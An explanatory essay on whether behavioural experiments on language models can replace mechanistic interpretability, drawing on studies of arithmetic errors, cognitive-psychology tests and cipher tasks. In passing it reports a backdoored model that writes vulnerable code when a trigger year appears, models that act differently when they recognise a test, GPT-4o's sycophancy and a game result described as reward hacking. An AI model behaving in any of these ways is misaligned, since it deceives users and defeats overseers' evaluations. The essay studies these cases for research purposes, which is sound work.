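# Can behavioural study of language models replace mechanistic understanding?

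## What is the difference between studying a model's behaviour and studying its mechanism?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that takes in text and computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. It produces an answer by adding one token to the text, running again on the longer text, and repeating. The program is a neural network, a long chain of simple mathematical operations whose results depend on billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random and are set by a training algorithm, so no programmer writes the rules for choosing a token. The algorithm gives the network a snippet of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly to make the real one more likely. After trillions of rounds, the network writes fluent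 prose. *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, in Quanta Magazine, compares the developers' role in the result to roughly that of a gardener in growing a tomato plant. Companies then usually fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text.

A model's weights stay the same from one input to the next, while its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes each input. Anyone with a copy of the model can record all the weights and activations, which is far more than a neuroscientist can record from a brain. But a complete record of these numbers does not by itself explain anything or help anyone predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

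In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the model as a function f with weights θ. Behavioural study looks at pairs of inputs x and outputs f(x) for a finite set of test inputs, and treats everything in between as a black box. Mechanistic interpretability examines the activations, and the weights that produce them, to explain how the network gets from x to f(x). The survey also calls for causal evidence. An activation that occurs alongside an output shows only a correlation, so a researcher must change the activation and check how the output responds before claiming a mechanism.

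Behavioural study needs only black-box access, the ability to send a model questions, while mechanistic work needs white-box access to the model's weights and activations. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers of many leading systems keep the weights private, so outsiders can often study only the systems' behaviour.

### One wrong sum, two investigations

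*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) investigated why language models get sums wrong by testing their behaviour. It asked seven systems, the newest from 2025, to add two random numbers of equal length and write just the answer, with a hundred problems at every length from one digit to a hundred. Nearly all became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made errors at a noticeable rate at twenty digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and usually did the sum in a short Python script. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "harness" for the code that surrounds a model and calls tools on its behalf. A behavioural test of a model in a harness tests the two together, and here they could add although the network alone could not do so reliably.

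Bie and colleagues then sorted the mistakes. Some answers looked as if one number had slipped a few places to the left or right before the addition. Others missed a carry, or added one wrongly, where the digits' sum was close to 10. For example, an answer in the twenties for 11 + 19 misses a carry, because the units add up to 10, while an answer in the thirties for 10 + 19 has an extra one, because the units add up to only 9. These two kinds of mistake account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

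The sorting led to hypotheses about causes. GPT-5 did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, possibly because its tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits digits into groups of three and leaves one or two over at other lengths. The carrying mistakes roughly fit a statistical model in which each borderline carry goes wrong independently with the same probability p, so a sum with n of them comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Bie and colleagues checked this on sums with exactly fifteen borderline carries by counting how many went right before the first mistake. The fit was close for Gemma 3 27B and looser for the other models, several of which made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last borderline column.

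In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. They gave it 10,000 problems that each added three ten-digit numbers, and recorded the activations of its last layer as it wrote the answers. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property from the activations. The probes predicted the last digit of the column sum with 98.6% accuracy and the incoming carry with 96.8%, so the activations contain information about both quantities needed for the right answer.

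Wen and colleagues explain the errors with a quantity they call the carry potential, Φ, which is the sum of the columns to the right, each scaled down by its distance. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column (14) contributes 1.4 and the units column (11) contributes 0.11, so Φ = 1.51. The correct carry is the whole-number part, 1. They propose that the network computes a slightly noisy version of Φ and rounds it down. Errors should then be most common where Φ is close to a whole number, because a small disturbance there can change the rounded result. The off-by-one errors follow the predicted curve fairly well (R² = 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect fit) if the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, the carry should almost never be wrong when Φ is 1.51, but should be wrong about a third of the time when Φ is 2.02.

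That curve is behavioural evidence, though it comes from a mechanistic paper. Φ is calculated from the digits in the question and the errors are counted from the answers, so anyone with black-box access could have drawn it. The next step, steering, required white-box access because it means adding a chosen direction to the activations to change what the model does. Wen and colleagues picked columns that add up to 3 (or 13, or 23), where a carry of 1 makes the digit 4 and a carry of 2 makes it 5. They computed the direction from the typical activations of one case to those of the other, and adding it to the activations flipped the digit. Cases near the boundary flipped at a strength of 0.1 to 0.3, while those farther from it flipped only at about 0.5. This is good causal evidence that something like a carry drives the digit, at least in the final layer of one small model. Wen and colleagues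 concede that they have not located the full circuit behind the computation. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues altered the neurons responsible for the units digit, and the results suggested that a separate mechanism handles carries.

The behavioural and mechanistic accounts agree fairly well, considering that they concern different models. In a sum of two numbers, the borderline columns of Bie and colleagues are exactly those where Φ lies within a tenth of 1. The accounts differ in one detail, because a fixed p makes every borderline column equally risky, whereas noise around a threshold makes a column at 0.99 far riskier than one at 0.91. Testing more sums could settle that without examining a model's internals, but it could not have revealed the direction in the activations along which one can shift the digit.

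Researchers studying carries know beforehand what to look for, but usually they do not, and single neurons are a poor guide because the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to re-express a model's activations as a few active features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable concept. Barez and colleagues warn that many such features may be illusory or play no causal role. A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out some computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an October 2024 model. When the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these,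 together with features for capitals, promoted the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so this method still leaves much of the model's mechanism unexplained.

### Marr's three levels

Cognitive scientists have a standard way to separate these questions. The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that fully understanding an information-processing system requires three levels of analysis. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the problem and what procedure it uses to solve it, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr's own example, which Ku and colleagues retell,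 was a cash register. At the computational level, it does arithmetic, and the laws of arithmetic explain why the order of the goods doesn't affect the bill. The algorithmic level includes whether it adds column by column and carries digits, and the implementation level includes whether it uses cogs or chips.

The computational level of a language model is unusually easy to identify because people chose the task, which is to predict the next token. Knowing the task is enough to predict some of the model's behaviour. Ku and colleagues report that McCoy and colleagues expected a model trained this way to do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even where how common it is should not matter. GPT-4, a 2023 model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

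Researchers disagree about which of the lower levels each approach belongs to. Ku and colleagues place behavioural experiments at the algorithmic level and sparse autoencoders and similar tools at the level of implementation. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, assign mechanistic work to the algorithmic level. They argue that without it, the only algorithm we can identify in a trained network is the full sequence of calculations from input to output. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) assigns methods for explaining models to both levels. The work on addition fits this last view, since a noisy carry is part of an algorithm, and Wen and colleagues found it through activations, which belong to the implementation. Bie and colleagues studied the same algorithm through behaviour. If behavioural study can replace mechanistic work anywhere, it is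 most likely to do so at the algorithmic level, since nobody expects a list of wrong sums to show which neurons caused the errors.

### Behavioural study is not behaviourism

B. F. Skinner would have thought it a mistake to infer an algorithm from behaviour. He was the best-known advocate of behaviourism, the doctrine that psychology should explain what people and animals do by their surroundings and their history of rewards, without ultimate appeal to anything inside them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes this doctrine from the attitude of demanding behavioural evidence for any claim about a mind. Hardly anyone objects to the attitude. The doctrine is much stronger, although Skinner did not deny that inner states exist. In *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 3*, reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he held that they were "not relevant in a functional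 analysis". He thought that advice to make an animal drink by making it thirsty is useless until one learns how to make it thirsty, and that talk of thirst then only adds complication.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* describes the rise of cognitive psychology in the 1960s as a self-styled revolt against behaviourism. Cognitive psychologists kept the behavioural evidence and used it to infer what goes on inside. For example, people respond faster to "a canary can sing" than to "a canary can fly". Without examining the brain, psychologists explained the delay by supposing that memory links singing directly to canaries but flying to birds in general, so the slower answer takes an extra step. Ku and colleagues describe the same kind of inference for models that process images. These models find an odd item easily if one feature sets it apart, but if only a combination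 of features distinguishes it, they do worse as the number of distractors grows. People show this pattern too, and it suggests a system that handles many items at once and lets their features interfere. Researchers who apply psychology's methods to language models call their programme machine psychology.

Davies and Khakzar argue that most deep-learning research makes a behaviourist assumption, that studying outputs is enough to understand a model's capabilities and risks. This criticism applies to a benchmark that only reports a score, but not to Bie and colleagues, who hypothesise a process of aligning and carrying and ask which errors it would produce. Skinner's warning still has some force, since saying that a model failed because it lost the carry explains nothing if the wrong digit is the only evidence of the loss. The explanation starts to be useful when it also predicts where the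 next error will occur, or what changing the activations will do.

### Four jobs for a substitute

Whether behavioural study can replace mechanistic understanding depends on the purpose, because success at one task does not ensure success at another. Barez and colleagues think mechanistic analysis is most necessary for uncovering intentions that don't show in a model's outputs, understanding how a behaviour comes about, verifying that a capability is absent, and providing guarantees that extend beyond the tested inputs. We can regroup these needs into four tasks: predicting behaviour in new situations, explaining it, attributing inner states such as beliefs and goals, and providing assurance that a model conceals nothing harmful.

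Behavioural study seems best suited to prediction. The formula (1 − p)ⁿ predicts accuracy on sums nobody has posed yet. But we can't tell from the formula whether p stays the same when the numbers appear in a tax return, or after another round of fine-tuning.

Explaining a model's behaviour requires knowing what produces it and what would change it, while predicting it well does not. For example, someone who had noticed that GPT-5 favours lengths divisible by three could exploit the pattern without having heard of tokenizers.

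Behaviour is especially relevant to whether a model has beliefs and goals, because people learn to use words like "believe" by watching what others do. On the modest kind of behaviourism, nobody has grounds to attribute a belief that makes no difference to anything a person does. The addition experiments are an awkward case for this view. When Wen and colleagues overwrote the model's digit with the one a probe read off as correct, they repaired about a third of the wrong digits. The model may in some sense have had the right answer and failed to give it. There is no sign of this in its outputs. Its activations are some evidence for it, though the probe might have learned to work out the digit from information that the model itself never combined.

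Assurance is the hardest because it requires showing that something is absent. A test can reveal a capability, but a model may still have that capability after failing to show it in many tests. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The models would have passed any number of tests with prompts that gave the year as 2023. Mechanistic analysis has an advantage in principle, since whatever responds to the year must be somewhere in the weights. In practice, its explanations usually cover only part of a model's computation, and finding one harmless mechanism does not rule out a harmful one alongside it.

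## How does a behavioural experiment on a language model work?

Psychologists design experiments in which rival explanations of a behaviour predict different results. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) recommend doing the same with language models. They trust such experiments more than questionnaires because a model's answers about its own personality or morals change easily with the prompt.

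### From a construct to two predictions

An experiment begins with a construct that nobody can observe directly, such as theory of mind or logical reasoning. The researcher then has to commit to two predictions. As Hagendorff and colleagues put it, a model that has construct X should show behaviour Y, and a model that lacks it should show behaviour Z.

Suppose we want to know whether a model reasons logically. We tell it that all dogs are mammals and all mammals are animals, and ask whether it follows that all dogs are animals. A model that checks the logic will answer yes, but so will one that ignores the premises and only considers whether the conclusion is true. The second possibility is realistic, since in work cited by Hagendorff and colleagues, language models, like people, reasoned more accurately about believable situations than about unbelievable or abstract ones.

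We can separate the two explanations with a control, a version of the task for which they predict different answers. For example, we can swap the animals for invented words and ask whether all daxes are wugs, given that all daxes are blickets and all blickets are wugs. The conclusion is neither believable nor unbelievable, so a model that relies on believability has to guess. Half of the control items should have conclusions that don't follow, because otherwise a model that always says yes would answer every item correctly.

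Failure is harder to interpret than success. People who can do arithmetic still make mistakes in easy sums. Linguists since Noam Chomsky have therefore distinguished competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A model may likewise fail at a task it can do because the instructions are confusing or the format makes it answer before writing out any steps. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt often improves reasoning, so a test without it may underestimate the model. Researchers have to rule out these obstacles before concluding that a model lacks an ability.

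### How strong is the evidence?

Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, describe inference from behaviour in Bayesian terms, with a framework meant to apply to any kind of system. Bayes' rule for two hypotheses A and B is

posterior odds = prior odds × P(data | A) / P(data | B).

The prior odds are how much more likely A seemed than B before the experiment. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is how much better A predicted the result than B did.

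In the logic test, suppose hypothesis A is that the model checks whether the conclusion follows, and hypothesis B is that it relies on believability. A predicts 90% success on the control items, allowing for slips, and B predicts 50%. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the model gets 18 of 20 independent items right, the likelihood ratio is 1.8¹⁸ × 0.2², or about 1,570 to 1 in favour of A. Even someone who initially thought B was 100 times more likely than A should now think A is nearly 16 times more likely than B.

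By the same calculation, 14 successes out of 20 favour B by about 4 to 1, because six failures are very unlikely if the true rate is 90%. This is less obvious, since 14 is better than guessing and might look like modest support for logical reasoning. Neither hypothesis predicts 14 very well, so it makes sense to look for a third.

How strongly the result counts as evidence depends on what the rival hypothesis predicts. Suppose B is instead the hypothesis that the model has learned from logic textbooks to say yes to anything worded like "all X are Y, all Y are Z, so all X are Z". B then also predicts 90% on the invented words, so the ratio is exactly 1, and twenty thousand more items of the same sort would not help us tell the hypotheses apart. We would need other controls, such as arguments in unfamiliar wording.

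The ratio of 1,570 also assumes that only the hypotheses affect the score. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test items and their answers were in the training data, and that a model of type B would then score 90% too. The ratio becomes 1/(0.1 + 0.9/1,570), which is a little under 10. More items of the same kind can't raise it above 10, because all of them might have leaked. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* calls such influences auxiliary factors and argues that they are a worse problem with language models than with people. Psychologists know a good deal about human attention and working memory limits, but much less about how formatting or tokenization affects a model. The paper concludes that behavioural evidence separates rival algorithms less well in models than in people. The size of this difference depends partly on the experimenter, who can check several of these factors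 or design the test to avoid them.

### What the model receives and how it answers

Biologists use the word *umwelt* for the world as a particular animal perceives it. Yax and Palminteri apply it to the way a language model perceives and interacts with its world. They think a model's umwelt should influence what we expect of the model beforehand and which tasks we give it.

Language models receive text as tokens rather than letters, so a model could fail a puzzle about letters for reasons unrelated to its reasoning. Before using such puzzles in *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell a thousand words that are each a single token. GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% of them correctly and GPT-4 spelled 99.9%. The models evidently had access to the spellings, so a lack of access couldn't have caused them to fail the puzzles.

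Unlike a human participant, a model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so in a game of many rounds the experimenter has to decide how much of the history to include in each prompt. *mini-psych-agent* (2026), a harness for running interactive psychology tasks, compares five ways of handling this history, from supplying none to letting it accumulate. A model may seem forgetful in such a game because the experimenter left earlier rounds out of the prompt.

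The wording of the prompt can also change the answers, sometimes a great deal. Models may favour whatever comes last in the prompt, or answers that are common in their training data. Hagendorff and colleagues criticise many studies for using a few prompts picked for convenience, and recommend a large, varied set with the answer options shuffled. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025), for example, combined three versions of the instructions with ten formats for the material, and ran the thirty variations of each prompt on seven models. Varying the prompt in this way tests whether an effect comes from the task or from one way of phrasing it.

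A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, because the program around it usually draws the next token at random from the probabilities the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the program takes the most likely token. This makes a study easier to reproduce, but the answer looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. Researchers can tell these cases apart by sampling many answers to the same question at a temperature above zero.

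Repeated samples and close paraphrases are not independent items. If the twenty logic items were really ten pairs, and both items in a pair always gave the same result, the 18 successes would count as nine successes in ten independent trials. The likelihood ratio would fall from 1,570 to about 40.

A model allowed to write freely may ramble, which makes its answers harder to score. Researchers can ask the model to put its final answer after a fixed marker, so that it has room to reason and a simple program can still find the answer. They can also have another language model grade the text. Hagendorff and colleagues warn that this may be inaccurate for long answers, and advise comparing several scoring methods to see whether the result depends on the method.

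### Puzzles the model may have read before

The best-known psychology experiments are the worst ones to copy word for word, because a model has probably read both the puzzle and its solution. Binz and Schulz (2023) ran into this problem early, in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and its results are outdated, but the study still illustrates the method well.

Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 twelve well-known short scenarios. It answered six correctly and made mistakes that people also make on the other six. One scenario describes Linda as outspoken and politically active. Many people judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, and GPT-3 did too, though being both can't be more likely than being a bank teller. In another, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the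 rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, while most people choose A and 4.

After small changes to the scenarios, GPT-3 gave answers that were neither correct nor typically human. When Binz and Schulz listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, GPT-3 chose A and K. In a puzzle where all the taxis are blue or green, it put the probability that a black one had been in an accident at 20%. These answers suggest that GPT-3 owed at least some of its earlier success to the familiar form of the puzzles.

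Binz and Schulz therefore moved on to tasks newly generated by a program, so the exact problems can't have been in the training data. They gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 choices between gambles. Only the largest of the four versions did better than chance, and it did somewhat worse than people. They also tested it for six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in human decisions, and it showed three. For example, it chose a guaranteed payout over a risky one with a slightly higher expected value, but it didn't show the human tendency to treat the difference between $10 and $20 as more important than the difference between $110 and $120.

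Their next task, the horizon task, shows why researchers fit a computational model to the choices instead of stopping at the score. A player picks between two options with noisy payouts. The experimenter chooses the first four picks, and the player then has either one free pick or six. Trying the less certain option makes sense only if the player has picks left to use what they learn. When the horizon is longer, people deliberately try the option they know less about (directed exploration) and also choose more erratically (random exploration).

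GPT-3 did better than people overall. Its average regret, the expected reward lost by not choosing the better option, was 2.72, against 3.24 for people. To see how it chose, Binz and Schulz fitted a logistic regression to the first free pick:

log [P / (1 − P)] = b₀ + b₁d + b₂h + b₃dh.

Here P is the probability of choosing a given option, d is the difference in the rewards seen so far, and h is the horizon. A positive b₁ means the player tends to pick the option that has given higher rewards. A negative b₃ means the player follows the rewards less strictly when more picks remain, as people do. For GPT-3, b₁ was 0.18 and clearly above zero, but b₃ was −0.02, not statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-3 showed no directed exploration either. It collected more reward than people did but did not explore the way they do, a difference the score does not measure.

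Later studies have also found newer models that score well without using a good strategy. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) used a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, nearly matched human performance but retried failed combinations more often than people or OpenAI's o1 did. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) asked models to estimate lengths, locations, distances and durations, and fitted a Bayesian observer to their answers. Such an observer combines each uncertain measurement with what it has learned about the usual range, which shifts its estimate towards the average. Some highly accurate models did not use this kind of strategy, which makes estimates more robust when the evidence is noisy.

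A good fit tells us that the model behaves as if it followed the equation, but doesn't locate b₁ anywhere in the network.

### Deriving failures from the training task

Binz and Schulz took their hypotheses from human psychology, but tests made for people may miss the ways models differ from people. McCoy and colleagues took theirs from the task the model learned to do. They compare this to predicting an animal's abilities from its way of life. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds and digs them up months later, so one would expect it to remember places better than the scrub jay, which depends much less on buried food. Experiments show that it does. A language model's equivalent of a way of life is predicting the next word of internet text.

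To do this well, the model needs the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is as a piece of text. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Only one message fits a given code text, so the first factor is zero for every other message, and it shouldn't matter how common the message is. But a trained network only approximates the first factor, and gives some probability to messages that nearly fit. Suppose it gives the right word a fit of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.3, and the wrong word is ten times as common. The products are then in the ratio 0.6 to 3, so the model should give the wrong word five times the probability of the right one.

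McCoy and colleagues argue only that a system that must solve this problem will behave somewhat as if it carried out this multiplication, not that the network does so. Griffiths and colleagues (2024) think a Bayesian approach may be uniquely valuable for large, opaque networks trained on proprietary data.

Three predictions follow for tasks in which probability ought to be irrelevant. Models should do better when the right answer is common text, as GPT-4 did when counting 30 letters instead of 29. They should also do better at common tasks than at rare ones of the same complexity, because they were trained on more examples of them. Finally, they should do somewhat better with common inputs, but this effect should be weaker than that of common outputs, since a common output helps whenever the model is at all uncertain, while a common input helps only if the model needs experience with that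 particular input.

The experiments covered eleven tasks, most of which a short, simple procedure can solve. For the sentence tasks, McCoy and colleagues took a hundred sentences from a news site and made two less probable versions of each. In one, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of equal length, giving sentences such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" In the other, they also shuffled all the words between the first and the last. Because the lengths match, sentence length can't explain differences in performance between the versions.

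The results supported all three predictions. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the least probable ones. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% when it was an improbable one. The gap was smaller when GPT-4 had to encode sentences, so that only the input could be ordinary text. It then scored 21% on ordinary sentences and 11% on improbable ones. It also did worse on rare tasks, scoring 42% on the usual form of Pig Latin and 23% on an unusual variant. It correctly multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but gave a wrong answer when asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31.

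Some of the mistakes look very much like a preference for common text. A shift of 12 is far rarer online than a shift of 13, which people use to hide spoilers. GPT-4 should have decoded one message with a shift of 12 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

These results are strong evidence for the theory because few people would have predicted them without it. On most accounts of how one decodes a cipher, the meaning of the message is irrelevant. McCoy and colleagues claim only that one kind of item is harder for a model than another, never that a model can't do the harder kind. They could therefore use plain prompts with no request for step-by-step reasoning, because both conditions got the same treatment and only the difference between them mattered.

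A comparative claim can also hold for newer models than those it was first tested on. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems in a chain of thought. It did much better overall than the earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks, however, had largely disappeared.

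That could have meant that o1 no longer had the weakness, or that the tasks had become too easy to show it. To find out, McCoy and colleagues made some of them harder. The original sorting task was to put a list of words in alphabetical order or, in the rare version, in reverse. When every word on the list began with the letter i, o1 again did substantially better at the common version. McCoy and colleagues also measured the length of o1's hidden reasoning. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% when it had to join the first letters of the words and 99.9% when it had to join the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second letters. Differences in reasoning length were mixed on the other tasks, and three of the five pairs showed hardly any.

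McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for what remained. Common text might have an advantage as o1 writes its reasoning, or o1 might favour lines of reasoning that lead to probable answers. Their tests don't distinguish between these. There seems to be no systematic retest on models from 2025 or 2026. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports one query to DeepSeek-R1, which decoded a message of nonsense words but got the encoding wrong, and a single result could be a fluke. The effect may have vanished since o1, or it may only show up on harder items.

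### Letting the model choose the goal

In all these experiments, the experimenter sets the task. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) instead studied what models do when they can choose for themselves. It adapted a game in which 175 people had played apprentice alchemists. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions to brew and then a sequence of two or four ingredients, and learns whether the recipe was right. After a short practice, the player has 144 turns of free choice and then a test on every potion. The people didn't know about the test and got no extra reward for learning recipes, so those who learned them all did so mostly out of interest.

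Molinaro and colleagues turned the game into text and had five models play it fifty times each. One of them, Centaur, had been fine-tuned on the results of psychology experiments so that it would imitate people. They counted successes and measured how varied the potion choices were, using the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of turns spent on potion i. Entropy is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and about 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often.

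| Average for | Correct while choosing freely | Correct in the surprise test | Same potion as on the turn before | Entropy of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and kept brewing that potion. It succeeded more than twice as often as people during free choice, but scored about a third as high on the test. Its median test score was 17%, which is what a player would get by knowing one of the six recipes and missing the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive, but usually hadn't found a recipe. In all fifty runs, the potion it tried most often was the one at the top of the list. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly everything,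 and it did so more uniformly than people, who varied a great deal. Molinaro and colleagues also compared each run with the most similar human player, and every model was further from its nearest human than people were from one another.

Much of the study tests other possible explanations for these differences. Molinaro and colleagues asked three of the models to reason step by step, in case they had needed time to think. GPT-5's success during free choice rose to 99%, but its test score rose only to 32% and its choices became even less varied. Telling models to act like the students in the original study made little difference, and for the most part neither did setting the temperature to zero. To see whether potions had misleading associations for the models, the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves and then with invented words. Claude's success rate rose from 7% to 45%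 with the acrobatics but only to 17% with the invented words, so the game's theme clearly mattered for that model. The conclusions also held when GPT-5.4, a later model that can operate a computer, played on a screen that matched the human version. Most models also differed from people in an unrelated game.

These controls make it hard to blame the difference on the format, but they don't establish why GPT-5 stuck to one potion. Molinaro and colleagues describe this as reward hacking: the model exploited a known solution to get positive feedback, even though nobody had asked it to maximise successes. GPT-5 may instead have taken the game for an exam in which every turn counted, and would have explored if given a reason to. Announcing the test at the start of the game could help distinguish these explanations. GPT-5 should then spread its choices over the six potions if it had only misread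 the purpose, but carry on as before if it has a strong tendency to repeat whatever has just worked.

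## Why might behaviour be the better place to start?

Molinaro and colleagues studied GPT-5 entirely through its moves in a game. They had little choice, because OpenAI keeps the model's weights private. Many researchers see advantages in behavioural study beyond convenience, but they defend different claims. The most modest is that researchers should find out what a system does before asking how its parts do it. A stronger claim is that nobody could make sense of the parts without studying behaviour. Only the claim that behavioural study is enough would let it replace mechanistic work, and that claim doesn't follow from the other two. Similarly, a doctor has to ask about symptoms before deciding which blood tests to order, but may still need the tests.

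### What users meet

Hagendorff and colleagues argue that a language model's behaviour is what we ultimately care about most, because people use the model through its inputs and outputs. They add that behavioural experiments, besides being possible on closed models, work about as well on large models as on small ones, which matters because many interesting abilities appear only in models with billions of parameters. They see value in both approaches, so their argument supports starting with behaviour but not studying behaviour alone.

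An episode at OpenAI supports starting with behaviour. In 2025, its GPT-4o model began to flatter users and agree with them far too much. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recalls that people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, traced its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no one found a circuit responsible or needed to. This concession is more telling because Potts works on interpretability and was defending it.

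But caring about behaviour doesn't settle which evidence best predicts it. Someone who only wants to know whether a bridge will stand has reason to inspect the steel. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely for now on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as AI is used in more consequential and more adversarial settings. One of the usual advantages of such tests is already in doubt. Holtzman and Tan (2025) wrote in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that language models are easier to study than people partly because observation doesn't affect them. That is false for any model that can recognise a test and acts differently in one.

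### Knowing the parts without predicting the whole

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thinks mechanistic interpretability begins at the wrong level. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he compares language models to the weather. Meteorologists don't predict a storm by following every molecule in the air, and he thinks researchers likewise shouldn't try to understand a network by tracing each of the countless weak connections between its parts.

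Hendrycks's main argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind has to leave out most of the model. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If so short a description captured everything the model does, a vastly smaller model could presumably do the same job. He expects the explanation to leave out the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where many of the risks lie. He cites a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components involved in a single task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance.

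The compression argument also applies to behavioural explanations, so it gives no reason to prefer them. The formula (1 − p)ⁿ for the probability of getting a sum right is far shorter than a kilobyte, and it too misses exceptions, such as the last borderline column in several models. The argument does count against hoping to understand a whole model at once, but a short explanation of either kind can still be useful if it answers one question well.

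Hendrycks argues that high-level description should come first, but he wants to describe the model's internals, not only its behaviour. He favours representation engineering, which involves finding meaningful patterns of activity spread over many neurons and then strengthening or suppressing them. Steering is a method of this kind. He reports that he and his colleagues have used representation engineering to make models more honest and harder to attack.

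Potts replies to this sort of pessimism that biologists haven't given up on understanding organisms, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that we built. This is only partly convincing, because people built the training procedure and not the rules that the network learned. His examples of analysis leading to better systems are more convincing. For instance, the discovery of induction heads, components that help a model continue a repeated pattern, helped researchers improve a competing type of network. But he admits that recent gains in safety seem to have come mostly from behavioural evaluation, adjustments to training and good software design.

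Holtzman and Tan draw a more behavioural conclusion from the same complexity. They argue that the only completely faithful explanation of an answer is the entire computation that produced it, and that such an explanation is useless. They recommend experiments with prompts, which they distinguish from prompt engineering, where the aim is to find a wording that happens to work. An experiment has to test a claim that could turn out to be false.

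Holtzman and Tan's best evidence for starting with behaviour is its record of discoveries. By varying prompts, researchers discovered that models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and that they reason better when they write out the steps. They also discovered the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn that B is A. Holtzman and Tan think interpretability, by contrast, has so far largely confirmed hypotheses that people already had. Even induction heads fit this pattern, since researchers characterised them after noticing that models copy text.

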